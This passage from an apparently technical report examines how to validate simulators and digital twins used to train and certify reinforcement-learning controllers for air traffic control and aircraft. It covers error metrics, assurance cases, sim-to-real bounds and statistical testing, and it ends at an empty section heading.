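The third exercise has the smallest mean horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits, so the mean alone would have been misleading. The researchers examined the outlying aircraft by hand and confirmed that none had a significant effect, such as creating or removing a conflict. Because the limits apply to each aircraft separately, they can miss errors in the distance between aircraft. If the twin misplaces two aircraft by 2.4 miles in opposite directions, the distance between them can be wrong by 4.8 miles, almost the full 5-mile minimum. Testing the distance between pairs of aircraft would catch this error.

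*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for 31 practice exercises. The average errors were well within the limits in every exercise, though an average over a whole exercise can hide outliers like those in the table.

Both comparisons are between simulators. They are good evidence that the twin reproduces the training college's exercises, but neither tests it against real aircraft. To do that, Pepper and colleagues replayed a week of radar data from July 2019, starting from the real positions and clearances and using reconstructed winds. They ran the replay with the twin's own model of aircraft performance, set to give its average prediction, and with BADA, a standard model maintained by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. For descending aircraft of the most common type, the Boeing 737-800, the twin's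 mean error was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in descent rate, compared with 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for BADA.

The twin is clearly better than the standard model, but this does not make it accurate enough. An error of 566 feet per minute in an aircraft's descent rate becomes an altitude error of more than 1,100 feet after two minutes, which exceeds the vertical minimum of 1,000 feet. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) also report in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the model's training data came from July to September 2019, a period that includes the test week. The week is a fair test only if the developers held out its flights. Even then, the test flights share weather patterns and airline procedures with training flights from the same summer, so a different season would be a harder test.

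### Mean error, distributions and calibration

A simulator that always gives the average prediction never produces an aircraft that climbs unusually slowly. Pepper and colleagues warn that many learning methods learn the exact, noise-free trajectories of such a simulator and then perform poorly in real traffic. The twin can therefore also generate random trajectories. It keeps BADA's energy equation, which relates climb and descent to thrust, drag and speed. It then draws corrections to those quantities from a distribution learned from past flights.

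To check the random trajectories, Keane and colleagues compare two distributions. Let $F(x)$ be the share of real flights with a value of at most $x$, and $\hat{F}(x)$ the same share in the simulator. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

$$D_{KS} = \max_x \left|F(x) - \hat{F}(x)\right|, \qquad W = \int \left|F(x) - \hat{F}(x)\right| dx$$

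The KS distance between the twin's descent times and the real ones for a 737-800 is 0.158, so the share of flights that have finished their descent after a given time differs by up to about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is 31.8 seconds, so the average times differ by at most that much. For the rate of descent, the Wasserstein distance is 180 feet per minute in the upper part of the descent and 187 in the lower part.

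Neither distance shows that the simulator responds correctly to a particular action. Suppose that two airlines have the same number of flights, and that one's aircraft always take 20 minutes to descend while the other's always take 24. The table compares three faulty simulators.

| Simulated descent time | Mean error | KS distance | Wasserstein distance | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two airlines swapped | 4 minutes | 0 | 0 | 4 minutes |
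| 22 minutes for every flight | 2 minutes | 0.5 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 20 or 24 minutes at random | 2 minutes | 0 | 0 | 1 minute |

The simulator that swaps the airlines gets every flight wrong but still scores perfectly on both distances. A policy trained in it would learn to start the slower airline's descents too late. Mean error reveals this fault, but it is the same for the other two simulators, even though only the random one prepares a policy for both kinds of flight.

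The last column is the continuous ranked probability score, which Keane and colleagues plan to use for predictions that take the form of a distribution. For a real outcome $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left(\hat{F}(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

where the second term is 0 below the real outcome and 1 from there upwards. For a single predicted value the score equals the ordinary error. It rewards a simulator for being uncertain when it cannot know the answer, and lower is better.

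Calibration tests the simulator's stated uncertainty directly. Keane and colleagues want the range between the predicted 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to contain the real value 95% of the time. Since a simulator could achieve this with very wide ranges, they also want a limit on the width. The overall figure can still hide poor calibration in some conditions. If the ranges contain the real value on 98% of ordinary flights but only 68% of flights in bad weather, and a tenth of all flights meet bad weather, the overall figure is exactly 95%. Dividing the evidence by aircraft type and phase of flight, as the project does, reduces this problem, but revealing the failure in this example would also require dividing it by weather.

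### The assurance case for the twin

Keane and colleagues organise all this evidence into an assurance case. Its top-level claim is that the twin has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses, in both UK en route airspace and the college's basic training exercises. The claim depends on how the case defines its terms. The airspace is the part controlled from the London Area Control Centre, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and the case excludes military and police aircraft except where they affect civil traffic. The intended use is to train and test AI agents by estimating what would result from a given clearance.

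Accuracy is agreement with real data, while fidelity includes whether the twin represents everything relevant. A replay measures accuracy only for events that the twin can represent. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait. Even if an aircraft's position were accurate to a tenth of a mile in every replay, a policy trained in the twin would have no experience of holding.

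Below the context, the argument divides into four parts. Each relies on the one before it.

| Part of the twin | Standard of comparison | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | The records have "descend now" where the controller said "descend when ready" |
| Virtual environment | Data from the pipeline | An instruction to fly faster than a given speed becomes an instruction to fly at that speed |
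| Trajectory predictor | Replay of recorded flights | Simulated aircraft descend too fast |
| Connection to AI agents | Messages sent, and assessment of the agents | A clearance arrives late or twice |

This division helps engineers find the source of an error. If a simulated aircraft starts descending too early, the recorded clearance may be wrong even though the aerodynamics are right. The project corrects such clearances by measuring on radar how long the real aircraft waited before descending, then relabelling the clearance to match. Without this correction, a replay would give the twin a different action from the one the pilot received, making the comparison meaningless.

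Each part contains narrower claims, and each claim needs evidence, its underlying assumptions and a justification for them. For example, one claim is that the predictor captures the variation among descending 737-800s. The evidence is the distances between distributions for airspeed, descent rate and descent time. One assumption is that airspeed is relevant, which is justified because the model learns it directly and it indicates how far the aircraft has travelled.

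Only some of the tests have fixed thresholds. Average predictions must at least beat BADA by a statistically significant margin. The twin also uses large language models to write traffic scenarios, and for these Keane and colleagues require a score of 100% on their instruction-following benchmarks, which GPT-5 reached after feedback on its mistakes. They set no fixed threshold for the distances between distributions, and begin by checking whether the curves look alike and whether the model has improved on its earlier versions. They argue that a suitable threshold depends on the aircraft type and the number of samples. That is fair, but it leaves the most important claims about uncertainty without a pass mark. A threshold could instead come from the task, for instance from how many seconds of error in the descent time would change a controller's decision.

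Keane and colleagues describe the case as a work in progress that sets out the evidence they must still produce and the thresholds it must meet. They do not claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. If the twin were to support live operations, they would want stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of the worst cases instead of the mean. They assume for now that engineers can assure the twin separately from the agents trained in it, but acknowledge that the two together might behave in ways that neither assessment would predict.

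### How the project assessed its agents

The project has used the college's examinations to assess two agents, neither of them trained by reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules that researchers wrote with the help of air traffic controllers, and Falcon uses numerical optimisation to search for efficient flight paths. In January 2025, instructors watched each agent direct traffic in three 30-minute exercises and graded it much as they would grade a trainee. A revised Hawk took the exercises again in August and received satisfactory grades for controlling, planning and coordination, but not for safety.

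Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, but the assessor still graded its safety unsatisfactory. Controllers must issue clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed, and Falcon did not always do so. Such grades are reasonably consistent. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, Carvell and colleagues found an agreement of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores were about as consistent for machines as for human trainees.

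The reinforcement-learning agent had a much easier test. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) placed two simulated Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet in invented airspace. The policy had to turn them along their routes while keeping them at least 5 nautical miles apart. It learned with 10-degree turns, which the software then combined into single larger instructions. In 100 test episodes, the aircraft came too close once, compared with nine times under a second policy that chose directly from a longer list of turns.

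One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The better policy also issued an average of 81 instructions per half-hour episode, or one every 22 seconds, for only two aircraft. A real air traffic controller could hardly work at that rate. The same policy type needed only about seven instructions when it did not have to avoid a collision.

The test provides no evidence about the reality gap because the researchers generated the training and test scenarios by the same random process in the same simulator. That simulator used a simplified version of BADA, so the evidence for the twin's more accurate probabilistic model does not apply to this policy. An applicant would have to validate the exact version of the simulator in which the policy learned. The test also counted only actual losses of separation, and Falcon met that standard but still failed on safety.

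A case study of the project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes a hypothetical near future in which a learned agent has passed the instructors' assessment and advises a controller in live airspace. The case study leaves open whether the agent should face that assessment. The scenario points to a gap in the validation, because the agent learned from clean and complete data, while live radar and flight-plan feeds can be late, noisy or missing. Replaying carefully prepared records would not show how the agent copes with these faults.

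### Rules that already require credible simulators

Road-vehicle rules are more developed than aviation's. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving use the same five criteria, and UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, has similar provisions.

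The European regulation requires much of the procedure described above. The manufacturer has to choose measures for comparing virtual and physical tests, define the accuracy it needs, characterise the uncertainty and state the domain in which the simulation is valid. Authorities can audit the documents and have tests repeated. The regulation sets no universal numerical threshold, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend one. This is more demanding than the "good degree of similarity" in the Delft framework, because the manufacturer must define similarity before claiming to have achieved it.

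NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The standard applies to models that inform critical decisions, and it grades their credibility from 0 to 4 on each of several factors. In the original 2008 version, a model's validation grade is lowest when it has been compared only with simple test problems, higher when it has been compared with experiments that resemble the real problem, and highest when it has been compared with data from the real system in operation. On a scale like this, Project Bluebird's comparison with another simulator would count for less than its comparison with radar records.

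These texts mainly concern simulators used to test or analyse a system. An aviation authority could apply most of their requirements to training simulators with few changes. It would need to add a check on the states that the policy seeks out during training, because the manufacturer's validation data may contain hardly any of them.

### What changes when a policy trains in the simulator

A simulator's average error depends on how often the recorded flights visited each region of the state space, and training changes how often the policy visits each one. Suppose a simulator is exact in 99 of 100 equally common regions and overstates lift by 30% in the last one. Its average error is 0.3%, which would satisfy most assessors. If the extra lift helps the policy earn reward, training will push the policy towards that region. Once the policy spends 80% of its time there, the average error along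 its own flights is 24%, even though the simulator has not changed.

Errors that favour no particular region cause trouble too, because training selects for high scores. Imagine $N$ policies that would all do equally well on the real aircraft. The simulator's score for each is off by an independent random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (assume a normal distribution). Picking the policy with the highest score means picking the one with the luckiest error:

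| Policies compared | Expected overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

The simulator is wrong about the policy the applicant wants to certify, even though it is right on average over all policies. In practice the effect is smaller, because similar policies have similar errors and some policies really are better than others. But it grows with training, so an applicant with more computing power could end up with a less trustworthy score.

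Learning programs have found simulator errors that engineers would probably not have thought to test. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Seekers learned to ride boxes across the floor to look over walls, because the simulation let them move a box while standing on it. In some versions of the game, hiders exploited faults in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena. Comparing the simulator with recordings of people walking around and pushing boxes would have made it look quite accurate, because nobody in the recordings would have tried to ride a box.

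Engineers can validate the simulator a second time, after training. They record the states and commands that the finished policy produces in simulation, reproduce as many as they safely can on the real aircraft, and compare the responses. They should keep the sign of each error, because a simulator that makes the aircraft look easier to control than it is does more harm than one that makes it look harder. If the comparison exposes a fault, they correct the simulator and train again. The new policy may rely on a different fault, so they have to repeat the check for each version and reserve some flights for the last one.

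### Training in more than one simulator

Another response is to start training in one simulator and finish in a better one. A policy that has learned to exploit a fault in the first simulator then has a chance to unlearn this. Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025), in *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, tested such a schedule at TU Delft, mainly to save computing time and energy. They trained policies to resolve conflicts between aircraft, first in a low-fidelity simulator and then in a high-fidelity one, for a fixed total of 3 million steps.

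They compared five learning algorithms. Two benefited strongly:

| Algorithm | Share of steps in the simple simulator | Change in reward in the detailed simulator | Change in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60% | +24% | −20% |
| DDPG | 40% | +37% | −16% |

Both changes are relative to training in the detailed simulator alone. SAC (soft actor-critic) therefore scored higher in the detailed simulator after training there for only 1.2 million steps than after training there for all 3 million. SAC and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) are off-policy algorithms, which store past transitions in a replay buffer and keep learning from them. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy has just done, gained almost nothing or got worse. Moec and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer may make switching simulators less disruptive.

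The results are encouraging for training but provide little evidence for certification. Moec and colleagues measured reward in the detailed simulator, without real traffic, so part of the 37% gain could come from exploiting that simulator's errors. They did not set out to study such exploitation. For an applicant, the simple simulator may not need to be very accurate, provided that the evidence for the detailed one is strong and that someone checks the final policy for behaviour left over from the first stage.

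A related method corrects for the cheap simulator's errors mathematically. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) combines a small amount of data from the target environment with a large amount from a low-fidelity simulator. The method estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the policy's weights. An estimate with a control variate has the general form

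$$\hat{g} = \bar{g}_{\text{target}} - c\left(\bar{g}_{\text{few}} - \bar{g}_{\text{many}}\right)$$

where $\bar{g}_{\text{target}}$ comes from the target environment, and $\bar{g}_{\text{few}}$ and $\bar{g}_{\text{many}}$ come from a small and a large batch of runs in the cheap simulator. The two batches have the same expected value, so the term in brackets averages out to zero however wrong the simulator is. If the small batch has random fluctuations in common with the target data, subtracting the term removes part of the noise. The cheap simulator's errors then make learning slower without steering it in the wrong direction. The catch is that the method needs data from the target environment throughout training. For an airliner the target would have to be another simulator, at least for dangerous manoeuvres, and the applicant would still have to validate that one.

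### An index of the reality gap

The measures so far describe how far the simulator is from the real system. Salvato (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real World Dynamical Systems*, proposes an index of what the difference costs in performance. It compares the return of the same policy in both places, averaged over a set $X_0$ of simulated starting states:

$$G = \frac{1}{|X_0|}\sum_{x \in X_0}\left[J_{\hat{P}}(\pi; x) - J_P(\pi; m(x))\right]$$

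Here $m(x)$ is the real starting state that corresponds to the simulated state $x$. A positive value means the policy does worse on the real system than the simulator predicted. Salvato applies the index to a learning algorithm together with a way of building the simulator, so engineers can compare two algorithms in one simulator or two simulators with one algorithm.

Salvato tried it on a small robot arm with six motors that had to move its tip to a target. The simulated motors reached their commanded speed at once, whereas the real ones needed time to speed up and settle. Salvato trained ten policies at each of three motor speeds and ran 900 tests on the real arm, using only combinations of start and target that every policy had mastered in simulation. Performance fell on the real arm at all three speeds. The index was lowest at 60 degrees per second, where the first simulated motor also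 matched the real one most closely. Salvato thinks the missing motor dynamics are probably the main cause, but draws no conclusion about the best speed because the motor comparison covered only one joint. The choice of test cases also tends to enlarge the measured gap, since it excludes cases where a policy failed in simulation but might have succeeded on the real arm.

For certification, the index is useful because it measures what matters to the user. It rises little for an error that the policy easily corrects, but a lot for even a small error that makes the policy fail. Because its value depends on the scale of the reward, no universal limit is possible, and Salvato leaves the user to decide what value is tolerable. Averaging can also hide serious failures. If the real return is 10 points higher than predicted from half the starting states and 10 points lower from the other half, the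 index is zero. An applicant should therefore report the individual differences, especially the worst.

Salvato also suggests using the index as a goal in training. Using it as the only goal would be a mistake, because a policy that fails equally badly in the simulator and on the real system has a gap of zero. The assessment would still need Salvato's other two criteria, how well the policy performs and how much effort it takes to learn. Since half of the formula requires data from the real system, engineers can calculate the index only for starting states from which they are willing to let the policy fly.

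## Testing a policy outside the conditions it was trained on

For conditions too dangerous to fly in, the applicant has to infer the policy's behaviour on the aircraft from its behaviour in simulation. The most general method is a worst-case bound, which holds for any policy and any kind of simulator error.

### How small errors add up

Suppose again that for every state and action, the next-state distributions of the simulator and the aircraft differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. We can then pair their random outcomes so that, whenever the simulated and real aircraft are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. While their states match, the policy gives them the same command, and neither can fail without the other. The probability that they have diverged by step $T$ is at most $T\varepsilon$, so their probabilities of failing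 by then differ by at most $T\varepsilon$.

A policy that acts once a second takes 3,600 steps an hour, so if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the hourly allowance for simulator error is 0.0036. Even if the policy never failed in simulation, the bound would permit a failure in one flight hour in 278. The FAA's strictest target for component failures, one in a billion per hour, is 3.6 million times smaller. The attitude controller acts fifty times a second, which raises the hourly allowance to 0.18.

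Requiring a smaller $\varepsilon$ does not help much, because engineers have to measure it. Suppose the real aircraft might have a one-in-a-million response that the simulator lacks. To rule this out with 95% confidence, engineers would have to observe about three million transitions from the same state with the same action, which would take 17 hours of recording.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show where the simple sum overcounts. Two aircraft that have already parted can't part again, but the sum keeps adding $\varepsilon$ at every step. Keeping track of how much the two distributions still overlap gives

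$$\left|\Pr_{P}(E) - \Pr_{\hat{P}}(E)\right| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

This bound never exceeds 1, so it rules out absurd results like the earlier bound of 10. It hardly changes the small numbers that matter in certification. For example, 0.0036 becomes 0.00359. Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound on expected reward is the tightest possible. In their example, one system stays in a good state forever, while the other has a small chance at each step of entering a bad state and never leaving it. Nobody can rule out such a case without knowing more about the aircraft.

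### Knowledge that tightens the bound

The bound uses the largest error in any state, even one the policy almost never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-4}$ in severe turbulence, which takes up 1% of the steps, and $10^{-7}$ elsewhere. Over 3,600 steps, the largest error gives an allowance of 0.36, and the average gives 0.004. Engineers can count the visits by running the policy, but they still have to measure the error in each region.

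The allowance also depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose the chance of eventual failure differs by at most 0.001 among all the states the aircraft might be in one step later. Each step then contributes at most $0.001\varepsilon$, and the allowance falls from 0.0036 to 3.6 in a million. Engineers can calculate these chances in the simulator, but they can't calculate which states the real aircraft might reach in one step, and overlooking a single state from which it can't recover raises the allowance back to 0.0036.

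Total variation also counts a tiny error as heavily as a large one. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a simulator that omits the static on a television in the background. It gets almost every detail of the next state wrong but predicts the value of every policy exactly. For continuous states, they often prefer measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which account for how far apart two outcomes are.

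With such a measure, feedback can help the applicant. In the simplified pitch controller with a gain of 5 and no delay, each step removes a tenth of the pitch error. If the simulator is wrong by up to 0.001 degrees per step, the simulated and real angles never differ by more than 0.01 degrees in the same gusts, however long the flight. Without correction, the difference could reach 3.6 degrees after 3,600 steps. An applicant who had to keep the error below 10 degrees could allow for the simulator's inaccuracy by testing for 9.99 in simulation. But this bound depends on the real control loop shrinking errors, and an actuator delay that the simulator omits can make them grow. For a neural network, someone would also have to prove that errors shrink throughout the relevant states.

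The other ingredient is a limit on the one-step error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) constructs one that depends on the state and the input, so it can be small in cruise and large near a stall. For each state variable, the limit caps the difference between one model's average response and the other model's response, and it holds over the whole state space with a stated probability. The chances of error add up across variables, so if each of ten limits has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, the guaranteed confidence that all ten are right is only 98%.

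Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy whose value is most wrong in the simulator can be treated as a reinforcement-learning problem, with a reward that measures the simulator's one-step error. To find and correct the errors that matter, a developer could train such a policy and collect real data where it goes. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. For an aircraft, however, developers may be unwilling to collect data in those regions.

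### What failure-free runs establish

Simulated test runs answer a narrower question, which is how often the policy fails if the simulator is right. If the policy fails with probability $p$ per run, the chance of $N$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

To show a failure probability below $10^{-5}$, an applicant therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000. The equivalent hourly limit depends on the length of a run. If each run lasts twenty seconds, a limit of $10^{-5}$ per run corresponds to 0.0018 failures per hour.

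Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. Suppose that the policy can fail only in severe gusts, which occur in one run out of 1,000. If 300 runs in severe gusts produced no failures, they would bound the failure probability in those gusts at 1%, and therefore the overall probability at $10^{-5}$. The saving depends on knowing how rare severe gusts are and on being right that nothing else causes a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops a version that remains valid with a finite number of weighted samples. Its guarantee accounts for both the probability of failure and the chance that the sample was misleading.

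Developers who find a failure usually retrain the policy and test again, but repeated testing weakens the evidence. If twenty successive versions are all unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses this by giving each test its own permitted error probability. The test collects trajectories from the production system in batches, recalculates an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost after each batch, and promotes the candidate once this limit is low enough. Developers may look at the results after every batch without invalidating the guarantee. If they divide 5% by $k(k+1)$ for test $k$, allowing a 2.5% chance of error in the first test, 0.83% in the second and so on, the chance of ever promoting an unsafe policy stays below 5%, however many versions they try.

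The $3/N$ limit holds only for the distribution of scenarios in the simulator. To get a limit for the aircraft, the applicant has to add the allowance for simulator error. With 300,000 failure-free runs and an allowance of 0.0036, the total is 0.00361. A billion more runs would reduce it by less than 0.3%.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use real trials to correct the simulator's estimate, so they need no assumption about the size of the gap. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, perform $n$ trials both on the robot and in a matching simulation, and $N$ more in simulation only. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ the matching simulated one, a simple form of the estimate is

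$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

Suppose a landing policy succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated landings. In 60 paired landings, it succeeds 58 times in simulation and 54 times on the aircraft. Subtracting this difference of 6.7 percentage points from 95% gives an estimated success rate of 88.3% on the aircraft. The 95% figure is precise because it comes from so many simulated landings, while the correction depends on the real ones.

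Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that picked up and moved objects. The policies had learned from human demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but the statistics don't depend on how a policy learned. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the average width of the 90% confidence interval for one policy's mean score fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their count, this saved more than 25% of the hardware trials otherwise needed for the same width.

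The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. For a second policy, which started from four different object positions, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and the method needed over 20% fewer real trials. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulator had predicted that one position was difficult, but not the smaller differences among the other three. A correlation measured on a mixture of easy and hard cases can therefore overstate how much the simulator helps within either group.

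Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculate how much a given correlation could save. They multiply the simulated scores by the best possible weight, which leaves a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

where $F$ is the real score, $\rho$ its correlation with the simulated one, $n$ the number of paired trials and $k$ the number of extra simulations. If simulation is free and $k$ is very large, the share of real trials still needed is $1-\rho^2$:

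| Correlation | Real trials still needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

A moderately good simulator reduces the number of real trials needed by surprisingly little. Luo and colleagues raise the correlation with the real score by training a function to predict it from the simulated score and features of the scenario, but paired trials used for training can't also be used in the estimate. Badithela and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals from this approach come with no guarantee when there are few real trials. In their simulated check, the intervals contained the true value less often as the number of extra simulations grew.

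Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, took a different approach, which Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, developed into confidence intervals. For every candidate value $\mu$ of the true mean score, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against that value before each real trial. After a score of $y_t$, the wealth becomes

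$$M_t(\mu) = M_{t-1}(\mu)\left[1 + \lambda_t(\mu)\,(y_t - \mu)\right]$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the stake. If $\mu$ is the true mean, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore excludes every candidate against which the wealth has reached 20, and the rest form a 95% interval. A collection of simulators determines the stakes, with more weight on those that have predicted the real scores well. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but not to an invalid one.

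Across Chen and Weng's tests, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of the established methods used for comparison, and 32% narrower with 30 real trials or fewer. Two of the robot tests had no matching simulator, so Chen and Weng used generic probability distributions instead. Testers can therefore get narrow intervals without a matching simulator, which means a narrow interval is no evidence that a simulator resembles the real system.

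Excluding rare failures still takes many real flights with these methods. Let $y_t$ be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The largest permissible bet against a crash probability of $\mu$ multiplies the wealth by $1/(1-\mu)$ after each safe flight and loses everything after a crash. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes about $3/\mu$ safe flights, so excluding a crash probability of $10^{-5}$ takes about 300,000 real flights, the same as without a simulator. Any method that stays valid however bad the simulator is has this limit, because the simulated runs might contain no information about the failure. Luo and colleagues also say that rare, extreme outcomes are not the focus of their work. These methods suit claims about average tracking error or success rate, which an applicant must also support.

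### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a policy

Another way to examine the gap is to change the simulator deliberately and measure how much change the policy can handle. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define a policy's tolerance as the largest set of parameter changes under which it still meets a formal requirement. They write the requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that vary over time, such as "the bank angle always stays below 60 degrees." Each run gets a score, which in this example is the smallest value that 60 degrees minus the bank angle reaches during the run. A negative score means the run violated the requirement.

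Calculating the whole set is intractable for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest change that causes a violation:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta - \delta_0\| \quad \text{such that some run with parameters } \delta \text{ violates the requirement}$$

where $\delta_0$ contains the normal parameters. They concentrate on small changes because these are more likely to occur in practice. The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a set of parameters, and the lower layer looks for the worst run with those parameters. Both use an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which generates candidates at random, keeps the better ones and samples new candidates around them. An optional addition compares the worst run under changed parameters with the worst run under normal ones and steers the search towards changes that make the two less alike.

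A version of the pitch controller shows why the search should vary several parameters together. With a gain of 7.4 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, either the delay or the strength of the elevator's response can grow by 112% on its own before the loop becomes unstable. If both grow together, the loop becomes unstable when each has grown by only 46%.

Zhang and colleagues tested six simulated systems, each with a learned controller. In one, a small racing car must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, and they varied how strongly it responds to steering and speed commands. Their baseline was existing search tools that treat the parameters and the run as a single problem. Each search had a budget of about 10,000 simulations and was run three times. The table gives the normalised size of the smallest change found that caused a violation, so lower is better.

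| System | Single-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with comparison of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

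Such results don't prove tolerance, as the lunar lander shows. An applicant using the single-layer search there could have reported no violations in 30,000 simulations, although the policy fails after one of the smallest changes in the table. A search can set an upper limit on a policy's tolerance, but it can't show that the policy is safe below that limit. No search method was best for all six systems, so an authority could reasonably ask for more than one.

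Two choices also affect what the result means. The distance weights equal normalised changes equally, even if a 20% change in mass is routine and a 20% change in air density is not. A single violating run counts as a failure, however improbable it is, so if random gusts could be of unlimited strength, no aircraft would count as tolerating any deviation. Zhang and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. The analysis is probably most useful to an applicant alongside measurements. For example, if the policy first fails at a delay of 0.21 seconds and bench tests put the actuator delay between 0.08 and 0.12 seconds, the margin is at least 0.09 seconds.

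### A fault-response policy with misleading sensors

Emergency policies have to work outside normal conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues studied a policy for a submarine reactor that has lost a coolant pump. Losing a pump can force a shutdown, which leaves the submarine short of power. The alternative is to let the coolant circulate by itself as hot water rises and cool water sinks. This flow depends on the angle of the vessel, and conventional controllers are hard to design for it.

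Their simplified model, which they presented at a 2026 conference, has two cooling loops, each with four heaters in place of the reactor. The policy switches heaters on and off to produce as much heat as possible without exceeding a temperature limit. It receives the vessel's angle and each loop's current and two previous temperatures. In simulation it kept the temperature within the limit from various starting temperatures and angles. When the researchers introduced a fault in a heat exchanger during a run, the policy turned more heaters off.

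One study tested robustness to modelling errors by adding errors to the temperature readings. At each step, an algorithm chose the error that would make the policy's choice of action least certain. A policy trained with such errors of up to 1 kelvin still kept the temperature below the limit in tests with errors of 4 kelvin, once the initial transient had passed. With larger errors the temperature exceeded the limit, although the policy's reward fell more slowly than that of a policy trained without errors.

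The policy's fourfold tolerance of sensor error beyond the training level is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the policy tolerates errors in the simulated physics. The experiment gave the policy a false temperature, which might have led it to choose the wrong heaters, but the water still responded exactly as the simulator specified. The experiment therefore changed the input to $\pi$ and left $\hat{P}$ unchanged. A heat exchanger that removes less heat than the simulator assumes would change $\hat{P}$, and the single injected fault was the only test of this kind. A tolerance search over heat-exchanger capacity and flow resistance would have been closer to the stated aim.

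Montana and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate the policy using only the two current temperatures, and it chose the same action in up to 97% of cases. The tree showed that the policy turns on all the heaters when one loop is much hotter than the other. Training never corrected this because the modelled physics prevents such large differences, and the researchers consider the behaviour arguably harmless for the same reason. That reasoning depends on the model matching the real system. A blocked pipe might produce such a difference, and the policy would then turn on all the heaters.

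### Proofs that cover a whole region

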